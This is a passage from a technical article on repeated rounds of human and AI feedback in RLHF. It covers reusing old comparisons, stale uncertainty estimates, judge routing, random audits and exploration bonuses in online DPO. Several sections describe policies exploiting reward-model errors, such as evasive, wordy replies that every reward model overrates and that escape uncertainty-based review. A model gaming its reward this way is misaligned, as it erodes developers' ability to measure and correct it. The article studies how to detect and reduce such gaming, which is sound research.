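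Two features of the experiment helped old labels stay useful. First, the gold model never changed, so an answer that won in the first round would still win in the fourth. Only the items changed, which is covariate shift. Second, the policies restarted from the original policy in each round. Early in each round, they therefore wrote answers like those in the oldest comparisons, and the reward model still had to rank them correctly. The old comparisons might have been less useful if each policy had continued from where the previous one stopped, but Wolf and colleagues did not compare pooling old labels with discarding them in that setting.

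With human reviewers, the first condition can fail. As noted earlier, Meta changed the questions it asked annotators as its AI characters developed. Pooling would then mix labels made under the old and new standards. A developer could check by having current reviewers rejudge a random sample of old pairs. If they agree with the old labels about as often as with each other, the old labels are probably still usable.

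Pooling human feedback across rounds has also worked in at least one other setting. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes agents that built towers as people instructed. After 55,000 episodes with an agent trained by imitation, the researchers trained a new agent, collected more feedback on its behaviour, and added that feedback to the old data. They ran only two rounds and left open how best to interleave training with data collection.

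### Combining reward models and restarting the policy

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from each round instead of pooling the comparisons. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging their scores nor averaging their parameters clearly improved on using the newest model. With 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round. These two methods require running every past reward model while training the language model, whereas pooling adds computation only to reward model training.

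The choice of starting point mattered more, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the latest version often failed to recover from overoptimization. On average, they overoptimized again in the second round, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because a policy that almost always gives the same kind of answer rarely produces different answers that a better reward model could reward.

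The blend sets the new starting parameters to

(1 − η) × previous starting parameters + η × latest parameters

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the latest policy. Blended policies improved steadily on average and benefited from a larger reward model, but the most overoptimized runs did not recover. Restarting avoids this risk but discards whatever useful behaviour the policy has learned, apart from what the comparisons preserve.

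For most methods, the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the best achievable score would have grown steadily. But the formula assumes that each round continues training the policy from where the last one stopped, and the runs closest to this assumption did worst, so the formula is a poor guide to what repeated rounds will achieve.

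Average scores also did not show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores. In every round, the two distributions drew closer at first, then moved apart again at high KL divergences. Later reward models stayed reliable farther from the original policy, but still became less reliable beyond some distance.

The experiment used very small models by 2026 standards and a gold model with none of the disagreements found among people. The ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the 200-nat threshold or the three rounds before gains flattened.

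### Whether the rounds must settle down

Wolf and colleagues point out that repeated feedback is a case of performative prediction, because each reward model shapes the policy that generates the answers used to train the next one. The convergence theorem guarantees a stable reward model only if small changes in the reward model have small effects on those answers. Wolf and colleagues doubt that this condition holds, because a small change in the rewards can greatly change the best policy.

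The KL formula from the first section can be used to estimate how sharply a policy responds to changes in the reward model. Suppose the original policy is equally likely to write either of two answers, and the penalty is 0.0001. A policy that fully maximises the objective would choose the first answer 99.3% of the time if its score were 0.0005 higher than the second's, but only 0.7% of the time if refitting the reward model made its score 0.0005 lower. This response is smooth in a strict mathematical sense, but probably much too steep for the theorem to apply. Real training usually stops long before the maximum, which makes the response gentler by an unknown amount.

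The theorem also requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction. The Bradley-Terry loss does not, because adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged. The flattening after three rounds is therefore an experimental result without a mathematical guarantee.

### Reweighting old comparisons

A simple reward model may be unable to fit pooled labels. In the length example, the best-fitting straight line slopes upwards for answers of 100 to 200 words and downwards for answers of 400 to 600 words. No single line can fit both ranges, however many labels reviewers provide. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes refitting the reward model so that it is most accurate on the current policy's answers.

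Their method needs no new labels. It multiplies each old comparison's contribution to the loss by

[π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] × [π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)]

where π₀ is the policy that wrote the two answers, π is the current policy, and both probabilities are for the same prompt. If the current policy is five times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the comparison counts ten times. This is the same principle as the weighting of patrol records by the chance of a visit.

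Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also base the KL penalty on distance from the policy at the start of the current stage instead of from the original policy. In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model scored the policy's summaries above reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. On a chatbot task, the method beat ordinary training by only about three percentage points.

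Much of this improvement may not come from the reweighting. Ackermann and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, with one run each:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| With the changed KL penalty only | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighting | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweightings | 71.7% |

The changed penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points are about as large as the variation in another test, where win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear pattern as the researchers adjusted the weights.

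The weights also varied little. Raw weights can vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues capped them at 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was therefore about 1.002, and a pair of answers that had become e²⁰⁰ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.82. In these experiments, the method mostly gave slightly less weight to answers that the policy had stopped writing.

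### When only new labels will do

Reweighting cannot provide information that the old comparisons lack. If they included no answer longer than 300 words, reweighting them could not show that quality falls beyond that length. In theory, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the weights are always defined. But a kind of answer that the original policy wrote once in a million answers would more likely than not be missing from all 278,496 pairs in Ackermann and colleagues' dataset.

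Having only a few examples is not much better. In the invented case from the first section, the only label on kind C in a batch of 1,000 would need a weight of 400, and the others would need a weight of about 0.6. By a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights), the whole set would be only about as informative as six equally weighted labels. Limiting the weights makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate no longer describes what the policy writes now.

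The method also assumes that people would still make the same choices and that users still send the same kinds of prompts. If standards have changed, reweighting can give more influence to labels that are now wrong. If users have started asking about something new, the old comparisons may contain no relevant prompts. Developers also need to know how likely the original policy was to produce each answer, which they may not know for data they bought or collected from several models.

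Dou and colleagues' method, MetaRM, also works without new labels. It trains the reward model to spread out its scores for the new policy's answers while preserving the old preferences. But larger differences between scores are useful only if the better answers get the higher scores, and confirming that requires judging the new answers.

### Practice in 2026

There is little public evidence about what leading developers now do. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many new teams avoid the cost of human comparisons by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

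AI feedback makes old labels easier to replace. If developers revise their standards, they can have an AI judge relabel every old pair, much as PEBBLE recalculated its stored rewards. Having people relabel the pairs would mean paying for each comparison again. But a policy can also learn to exploit an AI judge's errors, and relabelling with the same judge would not correct them.

Wolf and colleagues' simulation leaves out a practical problem with human data. According to Lambert, teams expect to discard more of the early batches for poor quality, while they and the labelling firm are still working out the instructions. Discarding old labels then makes sense even if the correct judgements have not changed. Teams may also have to book specialist reviewers weeks ahead and cannot always postpone the work until the next policy is ready, so some end up collecting comparisons on a model they no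 longer trust.

Automated feedback allows much shorter rounds. In *CAFE* (2026), a search agent and the critic that gives it feedback share one 7-billion-parameter model. Each round consists of 100 steps of reinforcement learning and one update on preference pairs from the agent's own attempts. The five rounds take about two days in total, or roughly ten hours each, compared with a week for Bai and colleagues' human comparisons. A later section describes Google DeepMind's test of an even shorter cycle, with continuous updates and labels directed to uncertain comparisons.

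## Uncertainty estimates after the policy has moved

Teams that collect fresh comparisons in every round can usually label only a small share of the policy's new answers. A natural plan is to label the answers whose reward model scores are most uncertain. The team estimates this uncertainty for one reward model and one mix of answers, and training can change both. A *stale uncertainty estimate* is one still in use after either has changed.

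More labels help with only some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose five reward models each give a 50% chance that reviewers will prefer answer A to answer B. The two answers may be equally good, in which case further labels would keep splitting evenly. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. If the five predictions instead range from 10% to 90%, their average may still be 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the models have seen too few answers of this kind. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more labels can reduce.

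### Three ways an estimate goes stale

Training can change how often the policy writes each kind of answer. Monday's list of the most uncertain answers may be entirely accurate, but by Friday the policy may rarely write such answers, as happened with kind B in the invented example in the first section.

Retraining the reward model can also change the uncertainty of an item whose text stays the same. A standard formula for linear models shows how:

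uncertainty = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

Here φ is the item's *features*, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. V is the identity matrix plus φφᵀ for each labelled item, so it records how much labelled data lies in each direction. With 100 labelled items at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), V has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new item at (1, 0) scores only √(1/101), or about 0.10, because reviewers have judged many items like it.

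Now suppose that retraining moves this item to (0.6, 0.8), because the model has learned to tell it apart from the others. Even if the team recomputes V and gets the same values, the item now scores

√(0.36/101 + 0.64/2) ≈ 0.57

All the labels are still there, but most are no longer relevant to this item. A team that relied on the old score of 0.10 would skip the item.

Using an old V with new features makes some scores too high and others too low. Suppose retraining rotates the features of all items, taking (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6). A recomputed V would rotate too, so every score would stay the same. With the old V, the first item would score 0.57 instead of 0.10, a false alarm. The second would score 0.43 instead of 0.71, which could hide a real gap. Recomputing V requires running the new model on all the labelled items, but it needs no new labels.

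An estimate can go out of date even within a single batch, before any labels return. Suppose the ten most uncertain answers are near-copies of each other at (0, 1). Each scores 0.71 when the team selects the batch. One label lowers the score of the rest to 0.58, and after nine labels the tenth answer scores 0.30. A team that ranks all the answers at the start therefore uses most of these labels on questions that the first few would have largely settled.

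The linear formula partly solves this problem, because V depends on which items reviewers label, not on the labels they give. The team can therefore update V after each pick and use it to choose the next item without waiting for a label. But the team cannot know in advance how the labels will change the reward model's features or the policy's next answers.

### Choosing in advance or during training

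Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, compared early and late selection for language models that learn from mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 30% of the problems, favouring those with high *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a model finds its own answers. In one version, the original model scored every problem before training. In the other, the current model scored each group of 256 problems just before an update, and training used only the most uncertain 30%. The table shows the gain from perplexity selection over random selection, in percentage points.

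| Model and test | Selected in advance | Selected during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | +0.2 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | −0.6 | +3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | −1.1 | +1.0 |

The contrast overstates the benefit of fresh scores. Selecting during training left only about 77 problems for each update instead of 256, and random selection did worse this way than in advance in five of the six cases. A fairer comparison is between perplexity selection during training and perplexity selection in advance. Selecting during training was better in all six cases, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Some of that gain may come from variety, since 50 updates could use up to about 3,840 different problems, compared with about 2,250 in the fixed subset.

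Yi and colleagues also propose their own rule, which favours problems where the model's uncertain answers tend to be wrong. With this rule, the larger Qwen model reached 72.9% on MATH, close to the 73.2% it reached when trained on every problem. During training, the rule can select problems only after the model's answers have been checked for correctness, so it reduces computation but not the number of labels needed.

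### Ensembles that resemble each other

Fresh uncertainty scores help only if they track the reward model's errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on 92,858 human comparisons of summaries. They fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Each member had its own randomly initialised final layer and trained on a different random half of the data.

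At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the one it scored as most informative for labelling, up to 4,096 labels. One scoring rule favoured predictions close to 50%, another favoured disagreement among the ensemble members, and a third used Thompson sampling. None did significantly better than random selection over five runs.

Gleave and Irving also tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a model on all the human labels and used it in place of the reviewers, so they knew the true probability of every choice. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were well calibrated on average, but the rank correlation between its disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. The estimates therefore showed roughly how often the ensemble would be wrong, but not which uncertain predictions were due to a lack of data.

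Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to that model, but this closeness may also reduce useful disagreement. The pool of summaries never changed in these experiments, so stale estimates cannot explain the result. The experiments also chose from existing pairs, so they may understate what selection could achieve with pairs written for the purpose. A later section covers epistemic neural networks, which are another way to obtain varied predictions.

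Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretraining in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, models of the same size were almost equally accurate. The smallest models, for example, averaged 65.8% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

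After a policy had trained against one of the reward models, the models' rankings of its answers agreed less. Agreement fell furthest when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models from different pretraining runs. The rise in disagreement as the policy moved is encouraging for uncertainty-guided labelling. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds also produced better policies than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds did better than a single reward model.

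But all the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every reward model gave a good score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

### How a confident error escapes review

Disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.9 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.3. The members then differ from each other by only about 0.3, but the typical error of each is √(0.9² + 0.3²), or about 0.95. Averaging five members reduces the error only to 0.91, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.9.

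Suppose all the reward models score long, evasive answers two points too high. A labelling rule that prioritises disagreement ranks these answers near the bottom of the list because the models agree on them. Training also makes the policy write more of them because they score highly. In the next round, evasive answers are more common but still rank low, so the new reward models are trained on comparisons that again underrepresent them. Meanwhile, labels go mostly to answers on which the models differ, a form of label concentration.

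Penalizing disagreement within the ensemble does not solve this. Eisenstein and colleagues tried subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average, which lowers the reward for answers whose scores vary. But an answer that all the members overrate keeps almost its full score.

Retraining the ensemble after each round may not help either, because new models with the same pretraining and the same comparisons may make the same mistake. Reviewers can find this kind of error only if they select answers for some reason other than the ensemble's uncertainty.

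### Data that suited an earlier model

Labels chosen well for one model can be less useful for training another. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this with three types of text classifier: a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM). Each model repeatedly picked the texts it was least certain about, and all three types then trained on its selection. Lowell and colleagues compared the results with training on the same number of randomly chosen texts.

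On film reviews, an LSTM trained on a random fifth of the pool reached 67.2% accuracy. It reached 67.0% when an LSTM had chosen the texts and 65.1% when an SVM had chosen them. Across the four classification datasets at this sample size, training on texts chosen by the same type of model beat training on random data in 10 of 12 cases, while training on texts chosen by another type did so in only 10 of 24. Many of the differences are small, but the pattern suggests that much of the benefit was specific to the model that chose the texts.

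The problem did not appear in a second task, finding names of people and places in text, where each model did better with data selected by the other than with random data. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) reports that reusing selected data is generally reasonable among pretrained transformers, the family that includes current language models, although it fails in some cases. Reuse works better when the two models would have picked similar items in a similar order.

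Successive versions of a reward model usually share an architecture and pretraining, so they probably resemble each other more than an SVM resembles an LSTM. The risk is greater when a company moves to a new base model and reuses its old comparisons. The texts to be classified stayed the same in Lowell and colleagues' tests, but a new policy also changes the answers to be judged, so the old selection may suit neither those answers nor the new reward model.

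### Correcting a sample of difficult items

Choosing difficult items also distorts any measurement based on them. Suppose a pool contains 10,000 difficult answers with a fault rate of 50% and 90,000 easy answers with a fault rate of 10%. The true overall rate is 14%. If a team labels 50 answers from each group, it will find faults in about 30% of the answers it labels.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. If the pool has N items and the team labels M of them, the mth item it picks has the weight

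vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ is the probability with which the rule picked that item at that step. In the example, each difficult answer is initially five times as likely to be picked as under random selection, so it gets a weight of about 0.2. Each easy answer is five-ninths as likely and gets a weight of about 1.8. The corrected estimate is

½ × 0.2 × 50% + ½ × 1.8 × 10% = 14%

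This adapts the inverse-propensity weighting from the section on police patrols to a pool in which reviewers label each item only once. If they label the whole pool, every weight equals 1.

As with the patrol records, the correction fails if some items have no chance of selection, as happens when a rule always takes the most uncertain item. If a rule never picks the 80% of answers on which the model is most confident, and their average loss is 0.1, the corrected estimate will be too low by 0.08. Weighting the selected answers cannot account for errors in the confident answers that the rule excludes.

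As a simple fix, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking an item at random with some small probability and following the usual rule the rest of the time. If the random share is 10%, an answer that the usual rule would ignore has a weight of about 10. The estimate is then unbiased but noisy, because a few random picks have such large weights.

Farquhar and colleagues found that using the weights to correct the training data can help simple models, such as linear regression, but can be useless or harmful for neural networks. Overfitting makes a neural network's training error look too low, while a sample of difficult items makes it look too high. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that these two biases partly cancel, so removing only one may not help. A team can sensibly use the weights to measure a model's error and leave them out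 of training.

The weights also make the reviewed items representative only of the pool from which the team chose them. If an earlier policy generated that pool, the corrected fault rate describes the earlier policy. To estimate the current policy's rate, the team would have to multiply each weight by the ratio of the answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the earlier one, as Ackermann and colleagues did for old comparisons. Multiplying two sets of uneven weights can make the estimate very noisy.

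### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A team can avoid much of the delay if a stronger AI model reviews uncertain answers while the policy trains. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their fast reward model has 8 billion parameters, compares two answers at a time, and was trained on 6,766 human comparisons. The slower judge is DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

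The fast model's uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

where λ is a scaling factor. Σ plays the part of V⁻¹ in the linear formula, except that comparisons the model predicted to be close count for more. Xu and colleagues compute Σ once and then freeze it together with the fast model. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, which make six pairs.
2. For each pair, the fast model predicts the difference in quality and computes u.
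3. If u is at or below a threshold, the system keeps the prediction. If u is above it, the judge compares the two answers.
4. The system converts the judge's verdict into a large positive or negative difference, or zero for a tie.
5. It averages each answer's differences from the other three. Training makes the answer more likely if the average is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A single call to the judge can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the fast model scores an answer 0.4, 0.2 and 1.5 points above the other three, for an average margin of 0.70. If the last pair is uncertain and the judge prefers the other answer, the system might replace 1.5 with −2.94, which corresponds to a 5% chance of winning. The average then falls to −0.78, and training makes the answer less likely.

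Xu and colleagues trained policies with three thresholds and compared each with a system that sent about as many randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The results are win rates for the first two benchmarks and a score out of 10 for MT-Bench.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Share of pairs | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
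| Uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| Random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Sending uncertain pairs to the judge usually gave better results than sending random ones, but the gains were small. On Arena-Hard, sending 6.4% of pairs at random produced a worse policy than using no judge, although the judge is much more accurate than the fast model. Either results vary by more than a point between training runs, or combining two reward scales makes the policy worse. In both cases, the 0.8-point gain from sending the judge 6.6% of pairs, chosen for uncertainty, is weak evidence that selecting by uncertainty helps.

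The evidence from fixed test sets is stronger. On RM-Bench, a difficult benchmark for reward models, the fast model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs to the judge raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. The judge alone reached 88.1%, so comparisons that the system did not send account for the remaining 6.2 points. On the hardest pairs, which often set good content against an attractive style, the fast model was right only 44.9% of the time, which is below chance. Routing raised this to 65.3%, still well short of the judge's 78.9%, which means that many of the fast model's errors were confident ones.

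This design prevents several kinds of staleness. The fast model's features stay fixed, the system computes u for each new pair, and the judge's verdict arrives before the next update. But the fast model isn't trained on the verdicts, so the same kind of pair can require a call to the judge every time it appears. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the verdicts to its training data, which would change its features and require the system to recompute Σ.

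### Calibration while the policy trains

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report more favourable evidence that a judge's confidence can stay reliable after the policy changes. Their judge, a model with 26 billion parameters, estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers by four other models, froze it, and used its probabilities to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. They knew the correct answers, so they could check the judge on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training.

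The main measure is *expected calibration error*, which sorts predictions into ten ranges and averages the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of correct answers in each range. The judge's error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge built on the same underlying model but with probabilities taken from its ordinary text output.

These figures compare two different judges, so they don't show how one judge changed as the policy moved. The evidence of stability comes from the first judge, whose average probability stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 training steps. Its calibration error was somewhat higher than the 0.048 measured on the answers used to calibrate it, but 0.048 is an optimistic baseline because the judge had been adjusted to fit those answers.

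The policy may also not have moved far. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its answers became about a quarter longer. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that the original model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct when only 17% were, and its calibration error was 0.11. They propose recalibrating it with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

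A judge's probabilities can be well calibrated without showing which of its judgements are wrong. A judge that gave every answer the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct answers, would have zero calibration error but would not help in choosing what to review. In the experiment on hard problems, the judge recognised 65% of correct answers and accepted 9% to 10% of wrong ones. If both figures use the same cut-off, about four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong. The study as a whole also warrants caution because each setting had only one training run and the authors' company built the judge.

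Formal guarantees have a similar limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches an interval to each reward score and proves that the interval will contain the true reward with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new answer are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. This assumption fails when the policy has learned to write different answers.

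Suppose the intervals are right for 92% of short answers and 52% of long ones. If 95% of the calibration answers are short, the overall rate is 90%. If training then makes half of the answers long, the rate falls to 72%, though neither the intervals nor the reward model has changed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during policy training may make their method less reliable. In their abstract, they claim that it reduces exploitation of the reward model and produces better policies, but their main experiments test only reward prediction on fixed datasets.

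### The value of a random audit

Reviewing a random sample of the current policy's outputs can catch confident errors, because the chance of review does not depend on any model's confidence. If a fault affects a share p of outputs, the chance that n random labels include at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1% of outputs, labelling 299 outputs gives a 95% chance of catching it. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the fault rate, so a fault in 5% of outputs takes 59 labels and one in 0.1% takes 2,995. But no number of labels will catch the fault if the selection rule never picks the outputs that contain it.

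The value of the audit depends on how likely the fault is and how much harm it would do. Suppose that in one week out of ten, training introduces a fault that affects 1% of outputs. The policy will write 100,000 outputs before anyone would otherwise notice, and each faulty one costs 1 unit. If catching the fault prevents the whole cost, 299 labels save an average of

0.1 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 95 units

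or about 0.32 units per label. The first 100 labels are worth about 0.63 units each, because they already give a 63% chance of catching the fault. Raising the chance from 95% to 99% takes another 160 labels, worth only about 0.025 units each.

Xu and colleagues' strictest threshold sent 7,668 pairs to the judge, so an audit of 299 random pairs would have increased the number of calls by only about 4%. The sample would have included some pairs on which the fast model was wrongly confident. But the audit would miss any error that the judge shares with the fast model, which is a reason to have people label at least part of the sample.

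The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, they need 598 labels for the same 95% chance. They may also dismiss a single bad answer as a one-off, since a sample of 299 will contain only about three examples of a 1% fault. Three examples are too few to correct a reward model, but the team can use them to find similar outputs and label those.

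Each audit also covers only the policy that produced the sample. If 299 random outputs contain no faults, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate was below 1% at that time, but the next update may introduce a new fault. A team that updates its policy weekly and wants this assurance after every update would need about 15,500 audit labels a year. If it can accept missing faults that affect fewer than 5% of outputs, it would need about 3,100.

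## Exploration bonuses in online preference optimization

A random audit can reveal faults in a policy's answers, but not good answers that the policy almost never writes. A policy trained only on judgements of its own outputs may therefore never learn to write better kinds of answer. An *exploration bonus* is an extra term in the training objective that favours outputs about which little is known. Many recent bonuses for language models build on a training method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

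### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, give a short derivation. It starts from the rule in the first section for the policy that fully maximises reward minus the KL penalty:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

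Here π₀ is the original policy and Z is the rescaling factor. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Every policy therefore has an implied reward for each answer, which depends on how much likelier the answer has become. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β ln[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β ln[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

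where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). DPO adjusts the policy directly to make the reviewers' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. If β is 0.1, a policy predicts a 75% preference for one answer over another only after making it about 59,000 times likelier, relative to the other, than it was originally.

The original method uses comparisons that developers collected in advance. Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed an online form:

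1. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A person or another AI model picks the better one.
3. The pair joins all the earlier pairs, and DPO fits a new policy to the whole set.

A common variant, iterative DPO, collects a large batch of pairs in each round. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call both forms passive exploration because new kinds of answer appear only through the policy's own randomness.

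### What the policy's own randomness misses

Suppose the policy writes a better kind of answer with probability 0.0001. The chance that 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 answers, contain no example of it is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. Labellers would need about 15,000 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Training on the first 1,000 pairs may make the unseen answer even rarer. If a familiar kind of answer wins most of its comparisons and becomes 100 times more likely relative to everything else, its share might rise from 10% to 92%. The unseen answer's probability would then fall to about 0.000009, although no reviewer had rejected it. The next 1,000 pairs would have a 1.8% chance of including it.

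The policy doesn't shift towards the rare answer because the comparisons contain no evidence that this answer is better. The KL penalty isn't the obstacle, since the first section showed that a weak penalty allows very large shifts for a small gain in reward.

Xie and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a choice between two answers. For any β below about 0.087, there is an original policy from which online DPO can remain at least 1/8 short of the best penalised reward for

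½ × exp(1/(8β))

rounds, and the chance of this does not shrink with β. At a β of 0.05, the formula gives only 6 rounds, but at 0.01 it gives about 134,000. Each round uses fresh answers from the current policy, so on-policy data alone does not solve the problem.

### The extra term in XPO

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) changes online DPO in two places. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy writes one answer to a prompt, and the original policy writes another.
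2. A judge picks the better answer, and the pair joins the earlier ones.
3. The algorithm chooses the policy that minimises

α × Σ ln π(ỹ) − Σ ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

After the last round, developers keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

The second sum is the usual DPO loss, where y⁺ is the preferred answer in each pair and y⁻ the rejected one. The first sum is new and covers the answers ỹ that the original policy wrote, with α setting its strength. Minimising this sum makes those answers less likely, so their probability shifts to other answers.

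To see why this produces optimism, rearrange the implied reward:

ln π(ỹ) = ln π₀(ỹ) + [r(ỹ) − β ln Z]/β

The quantity β ln Z is the highest penalised reward that any policy could achieve if the implied rewards were correct. Lowering ln π(ỹ) while r(ỹ) stays the same raises this estimate. But the DPO loss constrains the rewards of answers that reviewers have compared, so the estimate rises most easily through higher implied rewards for answers they have not compared. The policy then writes some of those answers, and the judge tests whether the higher rewards are correct. Upper confidence bounds follow the same principle but calculate a separate bonus for each option.

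A small example shows the cycle. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the original policy gives A a probability of 0.9999 and B a probability of 0.0001. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the algorithm can choose only between this policy and one with the two probabilities swapped, and that β is 0.1 and α is 0.002.

In the first round, both answers are almost certainly A, so the comparison provides no information about B. The extra term is lower for the swapped policy by 0.002 × 9.21, or about 0.018, so the algorithm switches to it. The second round compares B with A. If B wins, the DPO loss favours the swapped policy by a further 0.55. If B loses, the DPO loss favours the original policy by 1.30, and the algorithm goes back to writing A. But the swapped policy's advantage from the extra term still grows by 0.018 per round. After about 70 rounds it outweighs the 1.30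 and the algorithm tries B again, so a single unlucky judgement does not rule out B permanently.

The example also shows why one answer in each pair comes from the original policy. If both came from the current policy, an algorithm that had switched to B would compare B only with itself. Xie and colleagues note that sampling both answers from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration even when the original policy covers the good answers well.

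### What the theorem promises

Xie and colleagues prove that, with a suitable α, the best policy found in T rounds falls short of the best achievable penalised reward by at most an amount of the order

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C ln N / T)

apart from slower-growing factors. R is the range of possible rewards, V limits the size of the implied rewards, and N is the number of policies under consideration. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

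The number C, called *coverability*, replaces the exponential dependence on 1/β. It is the smallest number for which some fixed mixture of answers gives every answer at least 1/C of the probability that any allowed policy would give it. With two answers, an even mixture makes C at most 2, however rarely the original policy wrote the better one. Guarantees for passive methods depend instead on the ratio between the probability an allowed policy gives an answer and the probability the original policy gives it, which can approach 10,000 in the example.

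But C can be enormous. If the allowed policies include a separate policy for each of 1,000 different answers, and each policy always writes its own answer, no mixture can bring C below 1,000. The theorem removes the penalty for a poor starting policy, but searching a large set of unrelated answers still takes many comparisons. The theorem is most useful when policies are similar enough that a few comparisons can rule out many of them.

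The factor e^(2R) is another obstacle, because the required number of rounds grows with its square. The factor is about 7 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. According to Xie and colleagues, all earlier guarantees for Bradley-Terry comparisons have a similar exponential factor. It arises because a judge who almost always prefers one answer to another reveals little about the exact size of the gap between them.

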